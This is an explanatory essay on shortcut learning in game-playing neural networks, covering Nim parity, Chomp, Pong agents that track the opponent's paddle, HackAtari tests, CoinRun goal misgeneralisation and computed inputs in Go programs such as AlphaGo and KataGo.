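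Although the current position is enough to determine the best move in Nim, the previous one makes the calculation easier. Suppose a player has just left heaps of 3, 5 and 6, whose nim-sum is zero, and the opponent reduces the 5 to 4. In binary, that heap changed from 101 to 100, so only the last digit of the nim-sum has changed, and it is now 001. The player can restore zero by flipping the last digit of another heap, for example by reducing the 3 to 2. In general, if the previous nim-sum was zero,

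current nim-sum = old size ⊕ new size

where ⊕ adds two binary numbers without carrying, and both sizes refer to the heap that changed. However many heaps there are, the network only has to find that heap and compare its two sizes. A global parity has become a local one.

Riis tested this with 20 heaps of up to 15 counters, with the heap sizes written in binary. He generated each of a million examples by making a random move from a position with nim-sum zero, then labelled it with all the winning replies. He trained two fully connected networks of the same design on these examples, giving one only the current position and the other the previous position as well.

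The network given one position chose a winning move in 7.5% to 8.1% of test examples. If heap sizes are evenly distributed, the 15 possible nim-sums are equally likely after a random move, so always assuming the same one would succeed about 6.7% of the time. The network had learned little more than this rule. When given both positions, it reached 53.8% accuracy after 23 passes through the training data, 98.9% after 67, and 99.998% after 178. At the 23rd pass, all but two of the 46,206 wrong moves were wrong only in the last binary digit of the change, so the network had learned the other digits first.

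This is a large difference, but it comes from a single training run with perfect labels. The two-position rule also works only when the previous nim-sum was zero, which was true of every training and test example. If the aim is to play any position correctly, the rule is a shortcut, and a held-out test from the same source can't reveal this. A player who starts from a winning position still has to find the first move without the rule. Extra positions can mislead networks in other ways, as with the added stones in Go, where networks relied too much on the last move.

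A network can also get parity from more computation instead of more input. If two simulated players always take one counter at a time, the first player wins exactly when the total number of counters is odd, so the result gives the last binary digit of the nim-sum. Other fixed policies give the other digits. Riis trained a network to imitate four such policies and used the results of their games to classify 2,000 positions as winning or losing. All 2,000 classifications were correct, compared with 76.8% for one policy alone. However, two of the four policies gave the wrong result in about a quarter of the positions, so the network had not reliably recovered the whole nim-sum.

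A recurrent network could instead update the nim-sum one heap at a time. The AI researcher John Schulman had suggested this years earlier, in response to a 2017 challenge to build a system that discovers perfect Nim play. He also reported preliminary experiments in which a network was trained on the correct nim-sums. Riis proves that a simple update rule would work but does not train a network to find it. Neither he nor Schulman shows that a network would discover the calculation through self-play.

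### Connect Four and Chomp

Every position in an impartial game where the last player to move wins is equivalent to a single Nim heap, whose size is called the position's Grundy number. A position is losing for the player to move exactly when this number is zero. Zhou and Riis infer from this that the difficulties with Nim extend to impartial games in general. Riis later qualifies this, noting that not every impartial game requires the parity of many bits. That calculation arises when a game splits into many independent parts, as Nim does.

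*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) studied Chomp, which is impartial, and Connect Four, which is not. Chomp starts with a rectangular grid of squares. Players take turns picking a square and removing it and every remaining square that is neither above it nor to its left. The top left square is poisoned, and whoever takes it loses. In Connect Four, players drop discs into the columns of an upright grid and try to get four in a row.

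They trained convolutional networks through self-play, using nine residual blocks for Chomp, and compared a plain AlphaZero-style program with two alternatives. A multi-frame version, used only for Chomp, also received recent positions. An oracle-supervised version added a loss term that rewarded the policy head for choosing moves an exact solver had marked as best, similar to how some Go programs train on extra targets.

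On square Chomp boards, the plain program matched the solver on every winning turn in the games that Kong and colleagues list. The first player began with the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves one row and one column of equal length. After each reply, it made the two lengths equal again. This is two-heap Nim, which only requires comparing two lengths. The opening doesn't work on a board that isn't square because it leaves a row and column of unequal length.

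On two such boards, the plain program did much worse. The table gives results from 60 self-play games per version and from a small set of positions reached by random moves. The Chomp results include only positions with a winning move.

| Game | Version | Games without a mistake | Best moves in self-play | Best moves in random positions |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chomp 9×10 | Plain | 0 | 60.9% | 17 of 34 |
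| | Multi-frame | 0 | 48.3% | 6 of 34 |
| | Oracle-supervised | 34 | 94.8% | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp 10×11 | Plain | 0 | 47.4% | 14 of 35 |
| | Multi-frame | 0 | 46.3% | 10 of 35 |
| | Oracle-supervised | 60 | 100% | 29 of 35 |
| Connect Four | Plain | 0 | 78.5% | 33 of 56 |
| | Oracle-supervised | 0 | 84.9% | 43 of 56 |

Kong and colleagues acknowledge that the multi-frame results don't contradict Riis's results on Nim. A Chomp move can remove a whole block of squares, and no simple local calculation gives the new Grundy number from the boards before and after the move. The multi-frame program also made its first mistake on the opening move in every game. Riis's rule would not have helped there, even in Nim, because there was no earlier position to compare.

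The plain program's mistakes in Connect Four show that an AlphaZero-style program can miss the best moves in a game that is not impartial, so parity is not the only possible reason for imperfect play. Each Chomp program trained on only 7,000 games and each Connect Four program on 14,000, while AlphaZero played 21 million games of Go. Longer training might have reduced the mistakes.

Kong and colleagues suggest that the training signal from self-play and search is too weak to produce perfect play. The improvement with oracle supervision fits this explanation, since the architecture and the search stayed the same. It also shows that the convolutional network could represent many more of the best moves than it had learned through self-play. But an exact solver supplied those moves, so the method can't provide them for a game that nobody has solved.

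Kong and colleagues' conference abstract overstates their results by claiming perfect play in Chomp and near-perfect play in Connect Four. The oracle-supervised program made at least one mistake in every Connect Four game. On the 10×11 Chomp board, it played 60 perfect games against itself but missed the winning move in six of 35 random positions.

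## Misleading regularities in video-game training

Video games have no formula like the nim-sum that gives the right action on every screen, but researchers can remove an incidental regularity from a game and check whether a trained agent (a program that chooses actions) still plays well. In Pong, a simple Atari game, such a test exposed a shortcut in agents that had seemed to play very well.

### The opponent's paddle

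Pong is a simple version of table tennis. Each player moves a paddle up and down on one side of the screen and scores a point when the ball gets past the other paddle. The first player to reach 21 wins, so the final score difference ranges from −21 to 21. Agents normally train against the game's built-in opponent, which moves its paddle up or down to follow the ball's height.

The intended rule is to move to where the ball will arrive, but the opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that the paddle's height is a cue for the ball's. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measured this by letting an agent play at random for 100,000 frames and recording both heights every ten frames. The Pearson correlation was 0.996, so predicting the ball's height from the paddle's would leave a typical error of about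 9% of the standard deviation of the ball's height. The rank correlations were also high, at 0.995 (Spearman) and 0.964 (Kendall).

These figures come from an agent that loses nearly every point. The correlation may be weaker in games played by a skilled agent, which scores by sending the ball where the opponent's paddle isn't.

Delfosse and colleagues noticed the shortcut while studying an agent whose decisions people can read. The agent receives object positions instead of pixels and calculates relations between them, such as vertical distance. A small network learns to choose actions from these relations, and the researchers then convert it into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions. In Pong, the tree chose moves by the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The researchers suggest that the opponent's paddle was a more reliable guide than the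 ball because the game draws the ball with a flicker.

They then tested whether convolutional networks had the same weakness. They gave their network the last four frames in greyscale and trained it with PPO, a common method that makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected. The network averaged 16.4 points in ordinary Pong, compared with 14.6 for a human reference player and −20.7 for random play. When the researchers made the opponent invisible but left it playing, the results of both the network and the object-based agent fell to the level of random play.

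An agent can play Pong without seeing the opponent, because the ball's position is enough. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the object-based agent's inputs and retrained it, the agent scored 17.5 on average in ordinary Pong, about the same as before, and could also play when the opponent was invisible.

An invisible opponent still produces a screen that the network has never seen. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, report results for a version that keeps everything visible. The opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent, and follows the ball again after the agent returns it. They tested six agents that had trained only on the ordinary game:

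| Agent | Ordinary Pong | Opponent stands still |
|---|---:|---:|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

DQN is the deep Q-learning method behind the early Atari results, and the next three are variants of it. IMPALA, like PPO, trains a policy directly, but it collects experience from many copies of the game at once.

This test provides stronger evidence than hiding the opponent, because the paddles and the ball look the same as in training. The main change is that the opponent's height no longer indicates the ball's height as the ball approaches. Five of the six agents went from winning to losing heavily. The sixth, IMPALA, may not have used the cue much, since its small drop is within the uncertainty of the scores. IMPALA scored lower than four of the other agents in ordinary Pong, so anyone choosing an agent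 by that score would probably have picked one that depended on the opponent.

### What the saliency maps showed

Researchers had already used saliency maps to look for such problems. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made theirs by blurring one small region of a frame at a time and measuring how much the network's scores for the possible actions changed:

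saliency of a region = ½ Σ (score on the original frame − score on the blurred frame)²

The sum is over all actions. If a region contains the ball, blurring it makes the ball's position less certain.

Greydanus and colleagues trained a Pong agent that won more than 95% of its games, often with a shot that the opponent couldn't return. From watching it play, they thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But as the ball approached, saliency maps highlighted little except the agent's own paddle, not even the ball. After the winning shot, the maps highlighted only the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of actions that worked because the game was so predictable, and that it had overfitted to this opponent.

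The maps don't establish that the agent ignored the ball. The agent received one frame at a time and had a memory, so it could have worked out the ball's path from earlier frames. The method blurred only the current frame, which would then have little effect. In a preliminary test, Greydanus and colleagues weakened the memory by 1% and found that this affected the agent most just before the ball reached a paddle.

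Delfosse and colleagues found that their agents played no better than chance when the opponent was invisible. Yet importance maps for the same agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, so someone looking at the maps would reasonably conclude that the agents used all the right objects.

A simple calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose a network estimates the ball's height as

0.4 × height of the ball + 0.6 × height of the opponent's paddle

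A network might estimate the ball's height as 0.4 times the ball's actual height plus 0.6 times the height of the opponent's paddle. In ordinary play the two heights are nearly equal, so the estimate is accurate. If blurring shifts each object's apparent height by the same amount, the saliencies of the ball and paddle are proportional to 0.4² and 0.6², so both would show up clearly on a saliency map. But if the ball is at height 20 and the opponent has stopped at height 60, the estimate is 44, which is 24 pixels from the ball.

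The map correctly shows that the ball affects the output, but it doesn't show what the network computes from the ball or whether the ball alone would be enough to determine the output. The map would also highlight the ball if the network used it only to judge when to move and used the opponent's paddle to judge where.

Saliency maps work better when the cue is in a part of the screen that should be irrelevant. Greydanus and colleagues created such a case by adding a few "hint pixels" to the top of each frame. These pixels encoded the action that an expert agent was most likely to choose. The researchers trained some agents to predict the expert's actions from these frames, and trained control agents on frames with random hints. By the end of training, both groups scored at least as well as the human baseline. The researchers couldn't tell the groups apart by watching them play, but the saliency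 maps differed clearly in all three games tested.

They also showed 31 students videos of two such agents playing Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Without saliency maps, 35.5% correctly identified the control agent as more robust, while 48.4% chose the agent that used hints. With maps, 58.1% chose the control agent. Reliance on hint pixels is easy to recognise as a problem because they are not a normal part of Breakout, whereas a Pong player has good reason to watch the opponent.

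### Making Atari games easier

Pong's opponent is unusually predictable. To look for similar failures in other games, researchers built HackAtari, a collection of altered Atari games. The first version, described in *HackAtari* (2024), had 50 variations on 16 games. By the time Blüml and colleagues did their study, it had grown to more than 224 variations on over 33 games.

The games' source code isn't public, so HackAtari changes values in the console's memory while a game is running. To make the opponent in Pong motionless, the researchers found the memory cell that stores the ball's horizontal speed. Whenever the speed indicates that the ball is moving towards the agent, the software resets the opponent to its previous vertical position.

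Earlier tests had mostly made games harder, so a drop in score could reflect the added difficulty. Blüml and colleagues chose changes they expected to make the games easier or leave them equally difficult. They tested the six kinds of agent, all trained only on the original games, on 32 variations of 17 games, with 30 games per configuration. C51 was not available for every game.

The researchers also recruited people online to play 15 of the games, with one variation of each. Each person practised a single game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played its variation for 15. The paper reports 128 participants in some places and 134 in another. According to its appendix, 160 people finished, and 128 remained after the researchers excluded those who had stopped playing or had technical problems. Either total works out to about nine players per game.

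The table gives scores on the original game and then on the variation for some of these games:

| Game and change | People | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 18 → 36 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Frostbite: ice floes lined up and still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball red | 8 → 10 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
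| Boxing: player's character red | −3 → −1 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved 3 pixels | 238 → 287 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |

In Freeway, for example, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. When the cars were stopped, which makes crossing trivial, people's scores doubled, but DQN, C51 and i-DQN had an interquartile mean of 0.

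People improved on 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars that chase the player, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man. Blüml and colleagues suggest the players were tired by then, or had learned a safe route through the old maze that didn't work in the new one.

To compare changes across games, the researchers subtracted the score of random play from each result. If *A* is the agent's score and *R* is the random score on the original game, and *A*′ and *R*′ are the same scores on the variation, then

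performance change = ((*A*′ − *R*′) − (*A* − *R*)) / |*A* − *R*|

A value of −100% means that the agent has lost its whole advantage over random play. IMPALA lost more than 50% of its advantage on 10 of the 15 games, and the other agents generally did worse.

Applying the formula to the published scores gives the same count of ten for IMPALA, but the ten are not equally convincing. In Bowling, one of the ten, IMPALA's score rose from 45 to 62 when only the top two pins were in play. The formula counts this as a 57% drop because random play's score rose from 63 to 90. IMPALA was worse than random in both versions, so this result is weak evidence about shortcuts.

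Kangaroo is another doubtful case. The player is a mother kangaroo who must climb to the top floor to rescue her joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. Delfosse and colleagues found that agents tended to stay there and punch. Without monkeys, an agent that has learned only to punch them earns nothing. This fault differs from relying on the opponent's paddle in Pong because the game rewarded the punching itself. When Delfosse and colleagues gave their object-based agent an extra reward for approaching the joey, it completed the level.

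It is also unclear why IMPALA did better than the rest. Blüml and colleagues first conclude that architecture matters more than the training algorithm, citing IMPALA's more complex convolutional network, but later attribute IMPALA's results to how it collects data and updates its policy. The main text says that all the other pixel-based agents used the older, simpler network, but the appendix says that PPO used an IMPALA-style one. If the appendix is right, the type of network can't explain the difference between IMPALA and PPO.

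### Unfamiliar screens or shortcuts?

One possible objection is that the agents had never seen a motionless opponent or a red boxer, and that any network may fail on unfamiliar input. The failures would then show that the agents adapt poorly, but not that they had chosen their actions for the wrong reasons. Blüml and colleagues answer that people improved on most of the same variations, so a player who had learned the right relations should have been able to cope.

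The human results make it unlikely that the variations were harder, but the comparison isn't quite fair to the agents. People always played the variation last, when they had the most practice, and they could keep learning during those 15 minutes, while the agents' weights were fixed. The instruction page reproduced for Freeway also told players that the cars would be stopped. In several games, the improvement was small compared with the differences between players. In Pong, people's scores rose from −15.2 to −12.2, which is still a heavy loss.

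People know from experience that objects can change colour. An agent that has only seen a white boxer has no basis for treating a red one as the same character. Its rule depends on an incidental regularity, the boxer's colour, so it meets the definition of a shortcut. But the agent may have been relying on the right object and failed to recognise it in a new colour, which is a different fault from relying on the wrong object, such as the wrong paddle.

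Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the results. PPO usually scored 391 in Breakout. It scored 413 when the researchers coloured all the bricks red, but 4 when they coloured the paddle and ball red instead. The bricks fill far more of the screen, so the size of the visual change doesn't explain the drop.

The case for a shortcut is strongest in Pong because the researchers identified a particular cue, broke its link with the ball in two ways, and repaired an agent by removing the cue from its inputs. Few other variations have such a specific explanation. In Freeway, for instance, the scores show that agents depend on the cars' movement in some way, but nobody has established how. A useful control would change the opponent's colour in Pong but let it follow the ball as usual. If agents failed as badly as they do against the motionless opponent, unfamiliarity would be a better explanation than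 the shortcut.

### Objects instead of pixels

Agents that receive objects as input should at least be unaffected by changes of colour. Blüml and colleagues tested several such agents, all trained with PPO. Some received the screen with the background removed or with only the objects' locations marked. Others, including the decision-tree agent by Delfosse and colleagues, received lists of positions.

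Changing colours had little effect on most of these agents. In Boxing, an agent that received only the objects' locations scored 96 both before and after the colour change, while the ordinary network fell from 99 to −1. Changes to how a game worked still lowered scores. Both the background-removal agent and the location agent scored 33 in ordinary Freeway and 0 with the cars stopped. The decision-tree agent was least affected overall, with a drop of less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games.

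In Pong with the motionless opponent, the background-removal agent's score fell from 18 to 12, while the ordinary network's fell from 18 to −15. The background-removal agent's input still included the opponent's paddle, but the agent seems to have relied on it much less. Blüml and colleagues don't explain why. Representing the game as objects doesn't by itself prevent the shortcut, since the original decision-tree agent received a list of objects and still followed the opponent until the researchers deleted the opponent from the list.

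### A changing opponent

Removing a cue from the input requires knowing which cue to remove. Another approach is to vary the training so that no cue stays reliable. He, Rammohan and colleagues (2022), in *Does DQN really learn?*, trained Pong agents against earlier versions of themselves instead of the built-in opponent. These opponents don't have to follow the ball constantly, and they change as training continues.

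The experiments compared two forms of self-play. In Pool, each opponent was chosen at random from five recent copies of the agent. In Chainer, a new agent trained against its predecessor until it won by an average of more than 15 points, then became the opponent for the next agent.

Both kinds of agent beat a standard DQN agent by about 20 points per game at the end of training, although the standard agent had trained for longer. They were also harder to exploit. He and colleagues trained new opponents to beat each agent, as other researchers later did with KataGo. The opponents trained against the standard agent learned to win 21–0 within about a million steps. The later self-play agents were much more resistant.

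The researchers also trained linear probes on a network's last hidden layer to predict the height at which the ball would arrive on the agent's side. They used frames from the last 30 steps before it arrived. The probes' *r*² was 0.41 for the standard agent, 0.55 for Pool and 0.57 for Chainer. On a board 82 pixels high, these values correspond to a typical error of about 17 pixels for the standard agent and 14 for Chainer. Always guessing the average height would give an error of about 22 pixels.

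Self-play therefore seems to have modestly improved how the network represents the ball's path, but a probe can't show that the agent uses this information to choose its moves. He and colleagues didn't test their agents with the opponent hidden or motionless, which would have shown directly whether self-play removed the shortcut.

Self-play looks more helpful in Pong than in Go. The misleading regularity in Pong comes from a single fixed opponent, so changing the opponent weakens it. Self-play is a suspected cause of the blind spot for rings in Go because neither copy of the program tends to create the positions missing from training.

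### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, a platform game, the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so researchers can train an agent on many of them and test it on new ones. This prevents an agent from succeeding by memorising a few layouts, but it doesn't remove a regularity that all the levels share.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) showed in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that agents can learn a misleading regularity. They trained agents on a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin for testing, the agents avoided it and headed for the end of the level, according to Delfosse and colleagues.

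The goals "reach the coin" and "reach the end" earn the same reward in every training level. By the agreement bound, no number of new levels from the same generator could distinguish them. Which goal the network learns therefore depends on which is easier to learn. The end of the level is always in the same direction, while the coin is a small object that the agent would have to find on the screen.

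Researchers often call this goal misgeneralisation, a term that *HackAtari* applies to shortcut learning in reinforcement learning generally. It fits CoinRun especially well because the agent keeps its skills when the coin moves. It still jumps over obstacles competently but heads for the wrong place. The Pong agents, by contrast, could no longer return the ball.

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random place in a small share of levels. These agents ran past the coin less often at test time, and they did better the more such levels they trained on. Even rare counterexamples push training away from the shortcut, as in the logistic regression with a few exceptions to the cue.

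If 2% of levels have a randomly placed coin, and an agent that heads for the end happens to touch the coin in half of them, it misses the reward in 1% of all levels. This would be hard to notice in an average score, but the agent can avoid the loss only by taking account of where the coin is. Once it has nearly mastered the obstacles, those levels make up a large share of its remaining failures.

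Randomising the coin's position takes little work because a program generates the levels, but someone has to notice the regularity first, as with the hospital cue in the X-rays.

### When the previous action gives the answer away

In imitation learning, an agent learns to predict what an expert does in recorded games. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) showed that extra information can make the resulting agent worse, even though it should make the expert's actions easier to predict.

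"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that learns from recordings of the driver can predict braking almost perfectly from the light. But the light is an effect of braking, not a reason for it. When the network drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, and because the light is off, the network doesn't brake. A network that couldn't see the dashboard would have to learn from the road when to brake, and would drive better.

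Previous actions can mislead an agent trained to imitate an expert. De Haan and colleagues tested this in several simulated tasks, including Atari games in which they printed the expert's previous action on the screen. Agents trained on these screens earned less reward than agents trained without the printed action.

Experts usually continue what they are doing. If an expert holds each action for 20 frames on average, the rule "repeat the previous action" predicts 95% of the expert's actions. It fails only when the expert changes action, and these moments matter most for playing well. The rule would also score 95% on held-out recordings of the same expert, but an agent that followed it strictly would repeat its first action for the whole game.

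The agent also makes the problem worse as it plays. In the recordings, the previous action is the expert's and usually reflects what is happening in the game, but during play it is the agent's own, so one mistake becomes the cue for the next. Agents that learn from reward are partly protected because they train on the results of their own actions. An Atari agent that kept repeating itself would lose points, and training would then discourage the repetition.

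Greydanus and colleagues used hint pixels that also showed the network what the expert would do. The expert agent continued to supply correct hints when the network played, so the network's scores remained high. When the cue is the previous action, its source changes from the expert to the network as soon as the network takes over.

Deleting all past information would also remove what the network needs, since a single frame doesn't show which way a ball is moving. De Haan and colleagues instead trained a network to act on many different subsets of its inputs. They then used a limited number of trial games, or questions to the expert, to find the subset that produced good play. They could not have identified it from the recordings alone, because the previous action predicts the expert's choices so well in them.

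## Hand-made inputs and extra training targets

Removing an input can take away a misleading cue, as it did for the Pong agent that no longer received its opponent's position. An extra input can help by giving a network the result of a calculation it would rarely learn to do itself. Programmers can also add auxiliary targets, which are extra quantities the network predicts during training. Developers of Go and chess programs have tried adding both inputs and targets, and measured the effect on playing strength.

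### From a search to a lookup

A few lines of code can count a group's liberties. The code starts at one stone, visits every connected stone of the same colour once, and records each empty point next to them. It then assigns the number of recorded points to every stone in the group. Programmers usually give each number its own plane, so the plane for "one liberty" has a 1 wherever a stone belongs to a group with exactly one liberty.

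Suppose three black stones in a corner have only the corner point as a liberty, so all three have a 1 in that plane. A network needs only two layers to find White's capture. The first picks out black stones with a 1 in the plane, and the second finds the empty point beside them. Without the plane, the network would first have to work out which stones connect and which empty points they touch.

The code saves many more layers when the group is long. In a chain of 199 stones, a network that passes a mark from stone to stone may need 198 layers to link the two ends, whereas the code writes the same number at both ends before the network's first layer runs. It also counts correctly when the chain closes into a ring, because it records each point only once.

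Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, used such planes to train a 12-layer network to predict human moves. AlphaGo's policy network, two years later, had a similar set:

| Input | Planes in 2014 | Planes in AlphaGo |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stones of each colour, and empty points | 3 | 3 |
| Turns since each stone was played | 5 | 8 |
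| Liberties of each group | 4 | 8 |
| Liberties after a move here | 6 | 8 |
| Enemy stones that a move here captures | 7 | 8 |
| Own stones that a move here exposes to capture | none | 8 |
| A move here captures in a ladder | 1 | 1 |
| A move here escapes from a ladder | none | 1 |
| Legal moves (in AlphaGo, except those that fill the player's own eyes) | 1 | 1 |
| Rank of the player | 9 | none |
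| Constant planes | none | 2 |
| Total | 36 | 48 |

Most of these planes follow directly from the rules. The ladder planes are the main exception, since they encode the outcome of a tactic that may take dozens of moves. Even a constant plane can be useful. If every point on the board is 1 and the padding around it is 0, a first-layer filter can detect the edge and avoid counting liberties beyond it.

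The rank planes address the problem that a network trained on human games learns the players' habits along with their skill. The collection contained more games by weaker players, so a network without this input would mostly have imitated them. The trained network won 67.9% of its games against a fixed opponent when Maddison and colleagues set the rank input to 9 dan, the highest rank in the data, and 49.2% when they set it to 1 dan.

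### Better play at the same accuracy

The AlphaGo team trained the same network on different numbers of planes. Each version then played against the version with all 48, both without search and as part of AlphaGo's tree search:

| Planes | What they contain | Expert moves predicted | Wins without search | Wins with search |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | Stones and a constant | 47.6% | 25% | 15% |
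| 12 | The same and turns since each stone was played | 54.7% | 30% | 34% |
| 20 | The same and liberties | 54.7% | 38% | 40% |
| 48 | All inputs | 55.4% | 50% | 50% |

Adding liberties did not change the accuracy, yet the network won more games. This would make sense if miscounting liberties leads to a wrong move in only a few positions but often loses the game there. The team gave no margins of error, but the pattern recurred when they averaged each network's predictions over the board's eight rotations and reflections. The liberty planes then raised accuracy by 0.1 percentage points and the share of games won without search from 32% to 42%.

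The planes for move history, by contrast, raised accuracy by 7.1 points, far more than any other addition, but wins without search rose by only five. The last move is a strong cue for the next one, even for a network that is no better at predicting what the move achieves. Clark and Storkey, who built a similar Go network at about the same time, left this input out because they believed it would harm the network's play. AlphaGo's results don't support that belief, since the history planes raised the win rate with search from 15% to 34%. The planes may still have made the network more dependent on the last move, but ordinary games would not reveal this.

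### AlphaGo Zero's raw input

In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero became the strongest version of AlphaGo using only raw input, although removing computed planes should make a program weaker if they help so much. DeepMind (2017) described this as a departure from earlier versions, which had included hand-engineered features. AlphaGo Zero received the same 17 planes as its successor, AlphaZero.

AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. However, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, makes clear that the input was only one of many differences between the two programs. AlphaGo Zero learned entirely from self-play with search, whereas the older program had started from human games. AlphaGo Zero's policy and value heads shared one network, which was much deeper. It was also a residual network,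 in which each block of layers adds its output to its input, making deep networks easier to train. AlphaGo Zero's search no longer used rollouts, which are quick simulated games played to the end to estimate who is winning.

To measure the effect of the architecture, the researchers trained four networks on the same self-play games. Replacing the older design with a residual network added more than 600 Elo points, and combining the policy and value networks added about another 600. Together, these gains are nearly as large as the 1,446-point gap between the final AlphaGo Zero and the program that beat Lee Sedol, although the ratings come from different tournaments. The gains could therefore have hidden a much smaller loss from simpler inputs.

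AlphaGo Master is a better comparison. It had the same network architecture, training algorithm and tree search as AlphaGo Zero, but it kept the hand-made inputs and the rollouts, and its training started from human games. AlphaGo Zero beat it 89 games to 11, so a program of this size probably doesn't need hand-made inputs to play at the highest level. The result doesn't show that hand-made inputs are harmful, because the rollouts or the human games may have weakened AlphaGo Master.

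More layers can make up for missing inputs, at least in predicting moves. When Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero's architecture on human games, it predicted 60.4% of moves from the raw planes. The earlier AlphaGo networks had reached at most 57.0% with all 48 input planes.

Outside its network, AlphaGo Zero also had an exact simulator of the rules, which supplied its search with legal moves and removed captured stones. If the network missed that a group had only one liberty left, the search could still play the capture and give the network the board without those stones. It is harder for the search to correct a mistake that takes many moves to show up.

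### A chase across the board

A ladder is such a case. One player repeatedly threatens to capture a group, and the other can only escape by adding one stone at a time. Here are three positions on a 9×9 board, with X for Black and O for White:

```
start                the chase succeeds   the chase fails

. . . . . . . . .    . . . . . . . . .    . . . . . . . . .
. . X X . . . . .    . . X X . . . . .    . . X X . . . . .
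. X O . . . . . .    . X O O X . . . .    . X O O X . . . .
. . X . . . . . .    . . X O O X . . .    . . X O O X . . .
. . . . . . . . .    . . . X O O X . .    . . . X O O X . .
. . . . . . . . .    . . . . X O O X .    . . . . X O O . .
. . . . . . . . .    . . . . . X O O X    . . . . . X O . .
. . . . . . . . .    . . . . . . X O O    . . . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . . .    . . . . . . . X .    . . . . . . . . .
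```

In the left diagram, the white stone has one liberty, the point to its right. If White extends there, the group has two liberties. Black fills one of them, White extends again, and the chase moves diagonally down the board. In the middle diagram, the chase has reached the edge. White's 12 stones have one liberty left, the corner point, and Black captures them all.

The right-hand diagram starts from the same position with one extra white stone, in the seventh row and seventh column. The fleeing stones connect to it and have three liberties, so Black can no longer capture them. Black's stones are now weak because White can threaten two of them with a single move.

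Whether Black should start the chase therefore depends on a stone four rows and four columns away from the attacked white stone. The 7×7 area around the attacked stone is the same in both cases. On a full board, the deciding stone can be 14 points away in each direction, and the chase can last about 60 moves. Human players learn to follow the diagonal by eye. A tree search can play out the chase, but it has to follow one line very deeply, and the network guiding it may suggest moves elsewhere.

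A convolutional network could also follow the diagonal, and 14 layers would be enough for the full-board example. AlphaGo Zero had far more layers, but Silver and colleagues report that it learned ladders much later in training than they had expected, since ladders are among the first things people learn about Go.

Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) examined this in more detail in *ELF OpenGo*, using a program that closely followed AlphaZero's design. An early version had won all 20 of its games against four top professionals, but its estimate of its chances of winning sometimes fell suddenly, for example when an opponent exploited a ladder. The researchers then trained a new 20-block network on about 20 million self-play games and tested it on 100 ladder positions throughout training.

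The number of ladder mistakes generally fell while the learning rate stayed constant, rose after each reduction in the rate, and then fell again. The network still made these mistakes late in training. Increasing the search from 1,600 to 6,400 visits per move usually helped, but didn't eliminate them.

Tian and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks lack the right inductive bias for ladders and memorise particular situations instead. This would be a shortcut if what they memorised worked only when the deciding stone was in a familiar place. Tian and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the training data could also be responsible. A strong player who sees that a ladder will fail doesn't start it, so self-play games may contain few examples that would correct a misjudgement. Moving the deciding stone along the diagonal, one point at a time, would show whether a network follows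 the whole path or recognises only certain arrangements.

### KataGo's inputs

KataGo has a simpler remedy, because ordinary code works out the ladders and supplies the results to its network. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) gives the network 18 input planes. Three mark stones that the opponent can capture in a ladder, with one plane each for the current position and the two before it. Another marks every point where a move would catch enemy stones in a ladder. In the left-hand position above, the white stone would have a 1 in the plane for the current position. Adding the distant white stone would change it to 0, so a local filter can detect the effect of a stone outside the area it covers.

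KataGo's other computed planes mark groups with one, two or three liberties, moves that the repetition rule forbids, and areas that are safe even if the opponent makes any number of moves in a row. The remaining planes hold the stones, the last five moves and the extent of the board. Ten more numbers encode facts about the whole game, such as komi and the rules in use.

To find out how much each part of the design contributed, Wu repeated the first two days or so of training with one component removed at a time (an ablation). This table gives the ratings after the same amount of computation, and how much longer each weakened version took to reach its rating than the full program did:

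| Component removed | Elo rating | Training time compared with the full program |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 1,329 | 1.00 |
| Ownership and score targets | 1,139 | 1.65 |
| Global pooling | 1,153 | 1.60 |
| Computed inputs | 1,168 | 1.55 |
| Prediction of the opponent's reply | 1,255 | 1.30 |

Without the computed inputs, KataGo was 161 points weaker, so the full program would win about 72% of games between the two. The gap probably slightly overstates what the inputs contribute, because the run also left out two small adjustments to how KataGo passes at the end of a game.

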